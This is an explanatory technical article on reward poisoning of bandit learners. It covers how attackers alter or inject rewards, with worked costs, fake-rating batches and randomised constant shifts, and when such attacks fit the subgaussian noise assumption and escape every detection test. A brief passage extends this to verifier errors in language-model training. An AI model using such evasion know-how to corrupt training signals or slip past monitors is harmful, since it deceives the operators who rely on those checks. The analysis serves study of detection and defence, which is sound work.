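# Stealthy reward poisoning: when corrupted rewards fit the assumed noise model and escape detection

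## Bandits, poisoned rewards and the subgaussian noise assumption

Reward poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the rewards that a learning system uses to decide what to do. These systems repeatedly choose among several options, receive a numerical reward after each choice, and come to favour the options that have given high rewards. Anyone who can alter the rewards can therefore influence which options the system favours. Some changes are easy to spot because the altered rewards are too extreme or shift too abruptly to be genuine. Others produce rewards that could just as well be genuine, so no analysis of the rewards will find the attack. Which changes can be detected depends on what the operator assumed beforehand about genuine rewards. The usual assumption is that their noise is subgaussian, which means roughly that large deviations from the average are no more common than under a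 normal distribution.

### The bandit problem and two learners

Researchers mostly study poisoning in the stochastic bandit, the simplest setting where it can occur. A learner (the program that makes the choices) has a fixed number of options, called arms. In each round it picks one arm and receives a random reward from that arm's own distribution, which is fixed and unknown to the learner. It does not observe the rewards the other arms would have given. In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári trace the problem to William Thompson's 1933 article on medical trials, and the name to a two-lever gambling machine that Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush used in the 1950s to study human learning.

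A news site deciding which article to show each visitor faces a bandit problem. The articles are the arms, and a click is the reward. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) uses this example, as do the main papers on attacks.

The yardstick for a learner is its regret: the expected reward from picking the best arm in every round, minus the expected reward that the learner actually collects. Write μᵢ for the mean reward of arm i, Δᵢ for the gap between the best mean and μᵢ, and Nᵢ(T) for the number of times the learner picks arm i in T rounds. Then

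regret = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)].

Regret is thus a count of wrong choices, each weighted by the expected reward it loses. A competent learner has sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so the share of rounds it spends on inferior arms goes to zero.

Two learners recur throughout the work on poisoning. UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") picks each arm once. After that, in round t, it picks the arm with the largest index

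μ̂ᵢ + 3σ √(ln t / Nᵢ),

where μ̂ᵢ is the average reward from arm i so far, Nᵢ is the number of times the learner has picked it, and σ is the assumed size of the noise. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for an arm that the learner has hardly tried and shrinks as Nᵢ grows, so a neglected arm eventually gets another try, but less and less often. Basic versions of UCB assume rewards between 0 and 1; Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, derived the index above for subgaussian rewards.

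Epsilon-greedy is a cruder algorithm that picks an arm at random with a small probability εₜ and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. Usually εₜ shrinks in proportion to 1/t. According to *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), the regret per round converges to zero if εₜ decays at a suitable rate.

### An attacker between the arms and the learner

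In the threat model that Jun and colleagues set up and later papers adopted, the attacker sits between the arms and the learner. In round t, the learner picks an arm. The attacker sees the choice and the true reward rₜ, chooses a number αₜ, and passes on rₜ − αₜ, which is the only reward the learner receives. The attacker knows σ but not the arms' means, and Jun and colleagues tailored their attacks to the learner's algorithm.

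This attacker is powerful but plausible. In large recommendation systems, one module selects the article, another collects the clicks and a third updates the policy, so someone with access to the link between them can see everything this attacker is assumed to see. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) also considers an attacker who can reach the stored rewards only between updates, as on a site that logs clicks during the day and retrains at night.

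The attacker wants the learner to pick an inferior arm, the target arm. The attack cost is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|αₜ|. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, count an attack as successful if the learner picks the target arm in T − o(T) rounds with an attack cost of o(T), where o(T) means a quantity that grows more slowly than T. In a successful attack, the learner therefore picks the target arm almost always, while the average change per round goes to zero.

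In a running example, a site chooses among 10 articles over 10,000 visits, and the reward is each visit's engagement score. Scores are normal with standard deviation σ = 0.1. The best article, which the site happens to show first, has a mean score of 0.7. The target article has a mean of 0.5, and the other eight have means below 0.7. Any test that the site runs has a false-alarm rate of δ = 0.05. This rate, the number of arms, the noise level and the horizon match simulations by Wang and colleagues, but the means are only illustrative.

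The attacks by Jun and colleagues leave the target arm's rewards alone and lower the rewards of the other arms until their averages fall below the target's. The attacker changes rewards only when the learner picks one of those other arms, which becomes rare because an efficient learner avoids arms that seem inferior. Fooling the learner 10,000 times therefore takes far fewer than 10,000 interventions. Making the target article look good instead would require raising its mean above 0.7, which means adding more than 0.2 on nearly every visit, for a total of about 2,000.

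For UCB1, Jun and colleagues prove that with high probability the learner picks each non-target arm at most

2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) ln T

times, where Δ₀ is a safety margin that the attacker chooses when pushing the other averages below the target's. With a margin of 0.2 in the running example, this is about 23 picks for each of the nine other articles, or some 205 visits in all. The target article gets the remaining 9,800 or so. The changes to the best article's scores add up to at most about 19 by the same paper's bound. If the site runs for a million visits instead of 10,000, the bound on misdirected picks rises only from 205 to about 298, because the logarithm grows so slowly.

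In their simulations of a two-armed problem with a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, epsilon-greedy picked the inferior arm 6 times in 10,000 rounds without an attack and 9,994 times under attack. Over ten million rounds, UCB picked the inferior arm 156 times without an attack and in all but two rounds under attack. Keeping the algorithm secret doesn't help, because Liu and Shroff constructed an attack that forces linear regret on any learner that would otherwise have sublinear regret, without knowing which learner it is. The total change the attack makes to the rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

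Keeping the total change to the rewards small may not hide an attack, although Liu and Shroff treat it as the attacker's way of avoiding detection. In the UCB simulations of Jun and colleagues, the attacker made a large change near the beginning and the total grew slowly afterwards. The total was small, but much of it fell on a few early rewards, where a test could detect it. Whether a change stands out depends on what uncorrupted rewards can look like, which the noise assumption specifies.

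### Subgaussian noise

A random reward X with mean μ is subgaussian with parameter σ if, for every real number λ,

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2).

The left-hand side, as a function of λ, is the moment generating function of the noise X − μ. The exponential weights large deviations heavily, so bounding its expected value limits the probability of values far from the mean. The condition is called subgaussian because a normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets it with equality.

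Many other distributions also satisfy the subgaussian condition. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that any reward confined between a and b is subgaussian with parameter (b − a)/2, so a click that counts as 0 or 1 has parameter 1/2 whatever the click rate. An exponentially distributed reward fails the condition for every σ because its upper tail is too heavy. The standard deviation cannot exceed σ but may be much smaller, and a reward that never varies is subgaussian with any parameter.

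The practical value of the definition lies in the tail bound that follows from it. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Applied to exp(λ(X − μ)) for a positive λ, it gives

P(X − μ ≥ x) ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2 − λx),

and the choice λ = x/σ² makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely exp(−x²/(2σ²)). The average μ̂ of n independent rewards with the same mean μ is subgaussian with parameter σ/√n. Allowing for errors in both directions, one gets

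P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ x) ≤ 2 exp(−n x²/(2σ²)).

After 100 visits to one article in the running example, the probability that its average score is off by 0.05 or more is below one in 100,000. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, guarantees only that this probability is at most 4 in 100.

Wang and colleagues print the two-sided bound without the factor 2, which makes it false. For example, a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability has subgaussian parameter 1 and is always at distance 1 from its mean, but the bound without the factor puts the probability of this at 0.61 or less. The error does not affect their false-alarm guarantee, because their test uses the same interval widths that Jun and colleagues derived with the factor included.

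Learners rely on the assumption because they have to act on very little data. Under the central limit theorem, averages become approximately normal as n grows, but UCB1 must quantify its uncertainty after one or two rewards. The subgaussian bound holds for every n. When x is set to UCB1's bonus, the probability of an error that large in one direction, after a given number of picks, is at most t to the power −4.5. The index of a good arm therefore rarely drops below the arm's true mean. The learner needs a value for σ to compute the bonus. Lattimore (2017) notes in *A Scale Free Algorithm for Stochastic Bandits with Bounded Kurtosis* that most existing strategies need some such scale in advance, and proposes an alternative that instead requires a bound on kurtosis, which measures how extreme the outliers are relative to the spread.

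The assumption also does not specify the shape of the distribution, which helps an operator who knows little about the rewards but also helps an attacker, because more altered rewards fit a weaker assumption.

### What "clean" means

The learner assumes that the rewards have limited tails, are independent and share one mean, as the bound for averages required. "Clean" means that all three conditions hold, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

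If the tails are heavier than σ allows, a few enormous rewards can dominate an average even when the rest are ordinary. Independence fails if, for example, the site draws one score for an article and repeats it for every visitor. Even if that score is ordinary, 100 copies of it carry no more information than one, so averaging them does not reduce the error. The mean changes if the article goes stale and its expected score falls from 0.7 to 0.4 over the week. Each score may still have normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 around that day's mean, but the weekly average matches neither the fresh article's mean nor the stale one's.

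The clean class is the set of all unpoisoned reward processes that the learner's assumptions allow. Lattimore and Szepesvári call such a set an environment class. In the running example it is very large, because each article may have any distribution with parameter 0.1 around any mean, provided that its scores are independent draws from that distribution. The learner is not told that the scores are normal or that the means are 0.7 and 0.5.

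Honest data often fall outside the assumed class. An industry paper on recommendations, *Accelerated learning from recommender systems using multi-armed bandit* (2019), notes that theoretical studies often assume stationary environments and independent, identically distributed feedback, and that both assumptions are known to be false in its own case. In such a setting, a moving mean does not by itself show that there is an attacker. Recorded context can sometimes explain the change. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes contextual bandits as problems in which observable contexts completely explain the changes in the reward distributions. A dip that occurs every weekend, for instance, need not cause alarm.

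### Tests, and two ways to pass them

A detection test is a rule that determines from the record so far (arms picked, rewards received) whether to report an attack. Its null hypothesis is that there has been no attack, meaning that the record comes from some process in the clean class. Its false-alarm rate δ is the largest probability, over all processes in that class, that it reports an attack. Wang and colleagues repeat their test in every round, and their δ covers the whole run, so at δ = 0.05 a clean run has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm at any point in the 10,000 visits.

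A test's power is the probability that it detects an attack that is taking place. Power depends on the attack as well as the test, so a test can have high power against one attack and almost none against another. A test that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random with probability 0.05 has a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and power 0.05 against every attack. A test whose power against an attack only equals its false-alarm rate δ is therefore no better at detecting that attack than random alarms.

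An attack is indistinguishable if the rewards the learner receives under it have exactly the same distribution as those of some process in the clean class. Any test will then report an attack with the same probability in both cases, and on the clean process this probability is at most δ. The obvious candidate is an attack that subtracts the same constant from every reward of an arm. Observing the learner's choices as well as the rewards does not help, because the reward distributions and the learner's rule for choosing arms together determine the distribution of the entire record of choices and rewards.

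Wang and colleagues use a weaker notion of stealth. They fix one test with false-alarm rate δ and call an attack stealthy if the test detects it with probability at most δ, whatever the distributions of the arms. An indistinguishable attack is stealthy against every test with that false-alarm rate, but an attack that is stealthy against one test may be easy to detect with another. Suppose an attacker makes the scores of one article alternate between 0.35 and 0.45. The homogeneity test of Wang and colleagues checks for drift in the running average, which settles near 0.4, so it doesn't detect the attack. A test of independence would detect it after about twenty visits, because independent draws from a single distribution would alternate between those two values for that long with a probability of less than two in a million.

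## Which corrupted rewards still count as subgaussian

The subgaussian condition limits how far a reward strays from its mean, but not the mean itself. An attacker misleads the learner by moving means, so the condition constrains the attacker only if moving a mean also widens the spread around it. Whether it does depends on what the attacker knows when choosing the change. Below, X is the genuine reward, with mean μ and parameter σ, and the learner receives X − α.

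### Four kinds of change

Suppose α equals a constant c in every round. The mean falls to μ − c, and the deviation from the mean is still (X − c) − (μ − c) = X − μ, so the noise keeps the same moment generating function and the same subgaussian parameter. *Sub-Gaussian Error Bounds for Hypothesis Testing* (Wang, 2021) states more generally that distributions that differ only in their means share the same smallest valid σ. In the running example, an attacker can take 0.25 off every score of the best article. Its mean drops from 0.7 to 0.45, below the target's 0.5, and its scores are still normal with standard deviation 0.1. Subtracting 100 would also satisfy the condition, and the next section explains why a constant shift also passes every other test.

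An attacker can also vary the shift from round to round but settle each αₜ before the reward arrives, using only past rounds. Given the past, αₜ is a known number, so within the round it acts like a constant:

E[exp(λ(Xₜ − μ)) | past] ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2).

The subgaussian parameter is still σ in every round, but the mean, μ − αₜ, changes. Suppose the attacker subtracts 0.01 from the best article's first score, 0.02 from its second, and so on. Each score still has the assumed amount of noise around its mean, but that mean falls to 0.45 by the 25th visit. As with the article that went stale, only the changing mean violates the assumptions.

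Adding random noise does change the parameter. Let Z be noise with mean zero and parameter τ, drawn independently of X. The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, so

E[exp(λ(X − μ + Z))] ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2) · exp(τ²λ²/2) = exp((σ² + τ²)λ²/2),

and the new parameter is √(σ² + τ²). The same rule covers sums of any number of independent variables, as Zhang, Wei and Cheng (2023), in *Tight Non-asymptotic Inference via Sub-Gaussian Intrinsic Moment Norm*, set out. Noise with parameter 0.1 on top of the article's own 0.1 gives about 0.141, not 0.2.

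The attacker in the standard threat model sees the current reward before choosing the change, so α can depend on X and the multiplication above is no longer valid. If α always lies in an interval of length B, it has parameter τ = B/2 by the rule for bounded variables. Hölder's inequality then takes the place of independence. For any p and q with 1/p + 1/q = 1, it gives

E[exp(λ(X − μ) − λ(α − E[α]))] ≤ exp((pσ² + qτ²)λ²/2).

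With p = (σ + τ)/σ and q = (σ + τ)/τ, the bracket becomes (σ + τ)², so the altered reward's subgaussian parameter is at most σ + B/2.

An attacker can come close to this worst-case bound by exaggerating the noise. Raising every above-average score by 0.05 and lowering every below-average score by 0.05 makes B = 0.1, so the bound is 0.15. The standard deviation rises to about 0.143, and the subgaussian parameter can't be smaller than that.

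But an attacker who sees the reward can also move the mean without adding any noise. Suppose the attacker subtracts 0.2 from each of the best article's scores above 0.7. The bound allows a parameter of 0.2, but a direct calculation of the moment generating function shows that the parameter stays at 0.1. The standard deviation falls to about 0.064 and the mean to 0.6. The altered scores are independent draws from one fixed distribution that meets the assumption, so they belong to the clean class.

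### The room that a loose parameter leaves

Under these rules, an attacker can corrupt the rewards more when the operator assumes a larger σ than the rewards really have. If the true parameter is 0.06 and the operator assumes 0.1, the attacker can add independent noise with parameter 0.08, which is more noise than the rewards had to begin with, and the result still fits because 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.1². If the change depends on the current reward, the general bound guarantees a fit only up to B = 0.08.

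Mean-zero noise is of little use to the attacker on its own because it doesn't move an average in the long run, but it permits irregular attacks. Suppose the attacker tosses a fair coin at each visit and subtracts 0.16 from the score on heads. The change lies in an interval of length 0.16, so its subgaussian parameter is 0.08, and the mean falls by 0.08. The corrupted scores meet the assumed parameter of 0.1 exactly, although half of them are 0.16 too low. If the true parameter were already 0.1, the same coin would raise the standard deviation to 0.128, which a long enough record would reveal. When σ is tight, the attacker can therefore still use a constant shift but not the coin.

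In practice, researchers often choose σ by convention. According to *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024), they often set it to 1, and when they treat it as unknown, they commonly standardise the rewards or use an estimated variance instead. If an attacker has been adding noise from the first day, the estimate includes that noise, and the operator may, for example, assume 0.1 for rewards whose true parameter is 0.06.

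Even on clean data, the variance can be a misleading estimate of σ², which can be much larger. For an article that 5% of visitors click, the standard deviation of a click is about 0.22, but Wang's equations for variables equal to 0 or 1 give a σ of about 0.39. An operator who used 0.22 as σ would get confidence intervals that are too narrow, and a test built on them could raise false alarms more often than its stated rate.

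### Rewards with a fixed range

Many systems record only clicks or ratings on a fixed scale, so their rewards are bounded. Any reward between 0 and 1 is subgaussian with parameter σ = 1/2, and the proof does not assume that the reward is uncorrupted. An attacker who knew the full history and the current visitor could choose every reward by hand, and the condition would still hold in every round if the values stayed between 0 and 1. Assuming σ = 1/2 therefore adds no constraint beyond the range itself, and checking the tails amounts to checking that every value is within that range.

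There is even less to check with clicks, because a variable equal to 0 or 1 has only one adjustable quantity, the probability of a 1. Any stream of independent clicks with a fixed probability could therefore be honest. If an attacker deletes each click with probability 0.4, an article with a 5% click rate produces exactly the same distribution of rewards as an untouched article with a 3% click rate.

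The value 1/2 is also loose, because a 0/1 variable reaches it only when both outcomes are equally likely. With σ = 1/2, the tail bound for averages becomes Hoeffding's inequality, which Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, write as a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) around the true rate. At δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.136 after 100 visits and shrinks to 0.01 only after about 18,000. If an article has a click rate of 1%, an attacker could remove every click during those 18,000 visits and still keep the average within the margin.

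### What a sample can contradict

An operator who commits to a particular σ makes a claim that the data can contradict. For any j rewards with parameter σ, Zhang and colleagues give the bound

P(largest deviation above the mean ≤ σ√(2(ln j + t))) ≥ 1 − exp(−t),

which doesn't require independence. Take 10,000 scores from one article, with σ = 0.1, and split a 5% error probability between the two tails. Then all the scores should lie within about 0.51 of the mean. The operator doesn't know the mean but doesn't need it, because the highest and lowest scores should be no more than about 1.02 apart. A larger gap contradicts either σ = 0.1 or the fixed mean. This catches an attacker who makes a few enormous changes. It doesn't catch one who takes 0.25 off each score.

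A sample can never confirm σ in the same way, because the values that would refute it may be too rare to have appeared. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) bases its impossibility proofs on this fact. The proofs take two distributions that share a normal main component and differ only in a rare second component of weight τ (here a probability, not a noise parameter). A sample of n observations contains nothing from the rare component with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ, and in that case all the data come from the same normal component under either distribution. In the paper's example, with 200 observations and a weight of about 1.5%, the sample contains three rare values on average but none about 5% of the time. Those rare values can still account for much of the variance and determine where the mean lies.

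No test can reliably refute the weaker claim that rewards are subgaussian with some unspecified σ. Take exponential rewards with mean 1, which aren't subgaussian, and discard all values above 25. The truncated rewards lie between 0 and 25, so they are subgaussian with parameter at most 12.5. The chance that 10,000 exponential rewards include any value above 25 is about 1 in 7 million, so a test that rarely raises a false alarm on the truncated rewards will also rarely raise an alarm on the exponential ones. A longer record doesn't help, because a higher cut-off makes the two just as hard to tell apart.

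Estimating the parameter runs into the same obstacle. Liu, Xu and Xing (2026), in *Estimation of the sub-Gaussian Parameter*, start from the fact that the smallest valid σ² is the maximum over λ of

L(λ) = (2/λ²) ln E[exp(λ(X − μ))].

The estimator replaces the expected value with the sample average and maximises over a range of λ that widens slowly as the sample grows. The range must be limited because a few of the largest observations dominate the average when λ is large. The estimate converges to the true value for every fixed subgaussian distribution and grows without bound if the distribution isn't subgaussian.

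Convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so this is not the test that the truncation argument rules out. Liu and colleagues prove that no estimator is uniformly consistent over all subgaussian distributions, even when the parameter has a known upper bound. At every sample size, any estimator has a substantial error for some distribution. For rewards between −1 and 1, the worst-case error does shrink, but only in proportion to 1/√(ln n). Halving it requires raising the sample size to the fourth power, for example from a thousand observations to a trillion.

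The "sub-Gaussian plot" of Zhang and colleagues is an informal alternative. It resamples the data and plots the largest of j draws against √(ln j + 1). The upper edge of the plot is roughly straight for normal data and curves upward for exponential data. The method needs a large sample and does not guarantee a false-alarm rate. Shifting the mean does not change the plot's shape, so the plot would help an operator choose a noise model but not detect an attacker.

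Not knowing σ is an even bigger problem when an attack is suspected. Hammouda and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Luo and Gao on normal data in which an unknown fraction of the observations may come from any other source. Even if σ is known and the data happen to be clean, a confidence interval that allows for contamination must have length at least of order σ/√(ln n), whereas the ordinary interval shrinks like σ/√n. If σ is also unknown, no interval of finite length is valid. An operator who suspects poisoning therefore has to get σ from outside the suspect stream, such as from a fixed reward range or earlier data known to be clean.

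### Fabricated ratings within the valid range

Attackers often can't alter genuine feedback but can add their own. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) models such an attacker, who can register fake accounts. Each fake record contains an arm and a reward, which must lie within the valid range, such as one to five stars. The attacker can rate any arm, not only the one the learner just picked. The learner treats the record as real and updates the arm's average and count. Under UCB, the higher count shrinks the arm's bonus, so the learner is slower to try the arm again and discover that the ratings were fake.

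According to the paper, keeping fake rewards within the range makes them "indistinguishable from legitimate interactions". That is true of a single rating, since an honest customer could have given any legal value, but not necessarily of a batch. If a restaurant has 40 genuine ratings averaging 4.2 stars and an attacker adds ten one-star ratings, the average falls to (168 + 10)/50 = 3.56. Every rating is legal, and ratings from one to five are always subgaussian with parameter 2. But if 5% of honest ratings are one star, the probability that ten honest customers in a row would give one star is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

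The operator can detect the fakes without knowing that 5% of honest ratings are one star. Suppose two of the 40 earlier ratings were also one star. If all 50 came independently from one distribution, every ordering of them would be equally likely, and the chance that the last ten would all be one-star ratings is about 1 in 156 million. Scattering the fakes among the genuine ratings would remove the run, but there would still be too many one-star ratings. With an honest rate of 5%, ten or more one-star ratings out of 50 would occur about once in 6,300 batches.

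Zeng and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, noting that the fake rewards need not be identical as long as their average is low enough, and that a milder mixture looks more natural but takes more records. In the restaurant example, fakes averaging 2.5 stars need about 25 records instead of ten to have the same effect. No single rating looks odd any more, but the average still does. If the honest mean is 4.2, the subgaussian bound with parameter 2 puts the probability that 25 honest ratings average 2.5 or less at no more than about 1 in 8,000. The attack works by lowering the arm's average, so the attacker can vary the individual ratings freely only if the batch's average stays low.

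In one of the paper's experiments, UCB chose among ten films with click-like rewards based on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and the attacker promoted the least popular film. Over a million records, with 20 repetitions, the learner picked that film 99.68% of the time. It did so only 0.02% of the time when the same number of fake records were added at random times, so the attack's success depended on timing. Because of the risk of anomaly detection, the paper also tested a version that spread the fakes over small batches, and it worked equally well. But Zeng and colleagues ran no detector against either version. They describe their learner as passive, and leave filtering, auditing and the attacker's risk of discovery to future work. The experiments therefore support the claim that legal fake ratings can mislead an undefended learner, but provide no evidence about whether the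 operator would notice them.

A second experiment suggests that some of the fakes would have been conspicuous. The learner used Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess of each arm's mean from its current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest guess. Rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the means ran from 0.9 down to the target's 0.45. With an average of 17.65 fake records, the learner picked the target 99.99% of the time. The published settings imply that each of the nine other arms had about 14 genuine rewards when the attack began. For so few fakes to pull all nine averages below 0.45, their values must have been about −1.3 or lower, which is some 35 standard deviations below even the lowest mean. A single such value would contradict the stated σ. Whether a valid range protects the attacker therefore depends on how wide it is compared with the noise in genuine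 rewards.

The attacker may also act before the system goes live, when the operator loads historical ratings to give the learner a head start. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, tested this on MovieLens with the film *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669. After the attacker planted legal records in the history, UCB picked *Glitter* in every round. The paper's cost formula implies that an attack over a million rounds with ten films needs roughly 120,000 fake records, about two thirds of them positive ratings for *Glitter*. The paper acknowledges that the learner "uncritically trusts all offline data". An operator who compared the history with the live ratings would find tens of thousands of positive ratings for *Glitter* in the history, but fewer than 2% positive among its live ratings.

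In all these cases except the Gaussian one, the tail condition holds throughout, and the fakes are detectable because they violate the assumption that an arm's reward distribution, and in particular its mean, never changes. Wang and colleagues similarly explain that their homogeneity test catches earlier attacks because the altered rewards of an arm no longer look like draws from a single distribution. When rewards have a fixed range or σ is loose, detection relies mostly on the assumption of a constant mean, so it works only if the attack changes the mean at some point during the record. An attacker who had mixed in one-star ratings at random from the restaurant's first day, on average one for every four genuine ratings, would also have brought the average to 3.56 but left no change to detect.

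## When no test can tell a poisoned stream from a clean one

If an attacker scatters one-star ratings from a restaurant's first day, the operator has no clean period for comparison. The simplest attack of this kind lowers every reward from an arm by the same amount. The learner then receives the rewards that an uncorrupted arm with a lower mean would have produced, so nothing in the record distinguishes the two cases.

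### A constant shift from the first round

In the running example, suppose the attacker subtracts 0.25 from every score except the target's. The best article then appears to have a mean of 0.45. Now imagine a second site that nobody attacks, where the honest means are 0.45 for that article, 0.5 for the target, and 0.25 less than the first site's honest means for each of the other eight. Its scores are independent, their distributions never change, and their noise is subgaussian with parameter 0.1, so the second site belongs to the clean class.

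The two sites produce records with the same distribution. In the first round the learner has no data, so it picks each article with the same probability at both sites, and the score it receives has the same distribution at both. Its second choice depends only on that first result and perhaps on random numbers of its own, so the second round matches too, and so does every later one. Write π(aₜ | past) for the probability that the learner picks arm aₜ in round t, and q(r | a) for the probability density of the rewards it receives from arm a. At either site, the density of a whole record is

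∏ₜ π(aₜ | past) · q(rₜ | aₜ),

and every factor is the same at both.

A detection test uses only the record, so it raises an alarm with the same probability at both sites. This probability is at most δ = 0.05 at the second site, because that site is clean, so it is also at most 0.05 at the attacked site. This holds for any test, however complex, even if its designer knows exactly how the attacker works. A longer record doesn't help either. After a million visits, the scores received from this article would average very close to 0.45, but so would the scores from an honest article with a mean of 0.45.

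Bayesian analysis, which combines the prior plausibility of each explanation with how well it predicts the data, has the same limit. Every possible record is equally likely under the attacked site and its honest twin, so the data don't change the odds between them. An operator who finds an honest mean of 0.45 implausible may suspect an attack, but that suspicion comes from prior knowledge about articles.

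The learner cannot tell the two sites apart either, so it must behave the same way at both. It loses at least 0.05 in expected reward each time it shows something other than the target at the honest site, and 0.2 each time it shows the target at the attacked site. Over 10,000 visits, the best compromise is to show the target 2,000 times, which loses 400 at the attacked site and at least 400 at the honest one. A learner with sublinear regret on clean problems has to show the target almost always, so it loses nearly 2,000 at the attacked site.

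*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a "No Free Lunch" theorem for when any corruption is possible. Observed rewards then have no connection to true ones, so no way of choosing actions is safe. In the paper's example, a robot receives high rewards for standing in the shower. If those rewards are corrupt, the robot should do something else, such as baking cakes, but the rewards for baking could equally be the corrupt ones.

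The same reasoning applies to language models that learn from a verifier, an automatic checker whose decision to accept or reject an answer is the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compares a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's decisions, so the training record has the same distribution in both cases, and any monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Even someone who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't tell which from the record.

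### What the attacker has to know

Any constant shift stays hidden, but it changes what the learner chooses only if it is large enough. Jun and colleagues consider a learner whose regret grows logarithmically and an attacker who subtracts the same constant A from every non-target reward. They prove that the attack succeeds if and only if A exceeds the largest gap between another arm's mean and the target's. In the running example, this gap is 0.2. With A = 0.15, the best article would appear to have a mean of 0.55, still above the target's 0.5. The learner would keep showing it, and the attacker would subtract 0.15 from the reward on nearly every visit, for a total of almost 1,500, to no effect.

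Liu and Shroff allow a different constant for each arm, as long as it exceeds that arm's gap. The attacker can then subtract less from the rewards of articles that are only slightly better than the target. Their stated condition also requires a positive shift for arms that are already worse than the target, but the attacker can leave those arms' rewards unchanged.

The expected cost of a successful constant shift is of order A ln T. This expression hides how much depends on the margin by which A exceeds the gap. UCB1 keeps the indices of the arms roughly level, so one can estimate how often it returns to the best article in 10,000 visits:

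| Shift | Apparent mean of the best article | Times shown | Cost on this article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | about 230 | about 58 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | about 19 | about 8 |
| 1 | −0.3 | about 2 | about 2 |
| 100 | −99.3 | 1 | 100 |

Up to a point, a larger shift requires less total corruption because the learner gives up on the article sooner. Jun and colleagues find something similar for an attacker who knows all the gaps. If this attacker also knows the number of rounds T in advance, the margin that minimizes total corruption grows in proportion to √(ln T).

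Not knowing the gap is therefore less of an obstacle than the success condition suggests, because the attacker can subtract more than necessary. Subtracting 100 from each of the nine articles adds up to a total corruption of only about 900. In practice, an operator would notice a score of −99, but only from knowing something about scores that the noise assumption leaves out.

An attacker who wants to keep the shift close to the true gap has to estimate that gap while the learner runs, so the shift varies. The adaptive attack of Liu and Shroff subtracts the estimated gap plus an error margin that shrinks as data accumulate. With their formula at δ = 0.05, the attacker in the running example would subtract about 0.92 on average after one score from each of the two articles, and about 0.27 after 100 scores from the best article and 5,000 from the target. The mean of the scores the learner receives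 from the best article would therefore rise from about −0.22 to 0.43, whereas an unpoisoned article's mean would stay constant. The homogeneity test of Wang and colleagues is designed to detect this kind of drift.

### The exact limit for any two hypotheses

The comparison of two sites covers one kind of attack. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, give the limit for any pair of hypotheses. Let H₀ be the set of distributions that the record can have without an attack, and H₁ the set that it can have under the attacks that concern the operator. A test φ assigns to each record a number between 0 and 1, the probability of raising an alarm. Its risk is the sum of its worst false-alarm rate and its worst miss rate:

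R(φ) = sup over H₀ of E[φ] + sup over H₁ of E[1 − φ].

Random alarms have a risk of 1, so a test is informative only if its risk is below 1. Larsson and colleagues prove that the lowest risk that tests can reach or approach is

1 − d(C(H₀), C(H₁)),

where d is the total-variation distance and C stands for the closed convex hull.

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A single score from the best article is normally distributed around 0.7 if clean and around 0.45 if poisoned. The event that best separates these distributions is a score below 0.575, which gives a distance of about 0.79. If H₀ and H₁ contained only these two distributions, the best test would have a risk of 0.21 after one score and about 0.01 after four. The scores therefore contain plenty of information about the mean, but the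 attack stays hidden because H₀ also contains an honest article with a mean of 0.45, whose distance from the poisoned one is zero. The distance between two sets is the smallest distance between their members, or the limit that these distances approach, so the distance between H₀ and H₁ is also zero.

The convex hull of a set of distributions consists of those distributions and all their mixtures. To draw a record from a mixture, one picks one of the distributions at random and generates the whole record from it. Including the mixtures doesn't change the risk of any test, because the error rate under a mixture is an average of the error rates under the original distributions, which cannot exceed the worst of them.

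An attacker can therefore randomise the shift and remain hidden. Suppose the attacker tosses a coin once, before the first visit, and subtracts 0.25 from every non-target score if it lands heads or 0.35 if it lands tails. Any test raises an alarm with probability at most 0.05 in either case, and so at most 0.05 overall. The record's distribution is a mixture of those of two clean processes, not that of any single one, but the attack is just as well hidden. Tossing the coin again at every visit would add noise to each score, which a test could detect in a long record if σ is tight.

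### Why subgaussian classes needed a new theorem

An older version of the formula appeared in a 1955 article by Charles Kraft, who credited Lucien Le Cam. This version requires a common dominating measure, a single way of assigning weight to sets of outcomes such that any set with zero weight has probability zero under every distribution in either hypothesis. Ordinary length works for normal distributions, but no such measure exists for the class of all subgaussian distributions with a given σ. A constant reward is subgaussian, so for every real number x, the class contains an arm that always gives a reward of x. A dominating measure would therefore need to give positive weight to every real number, but the measures the theorem allows can do so for only countably many.

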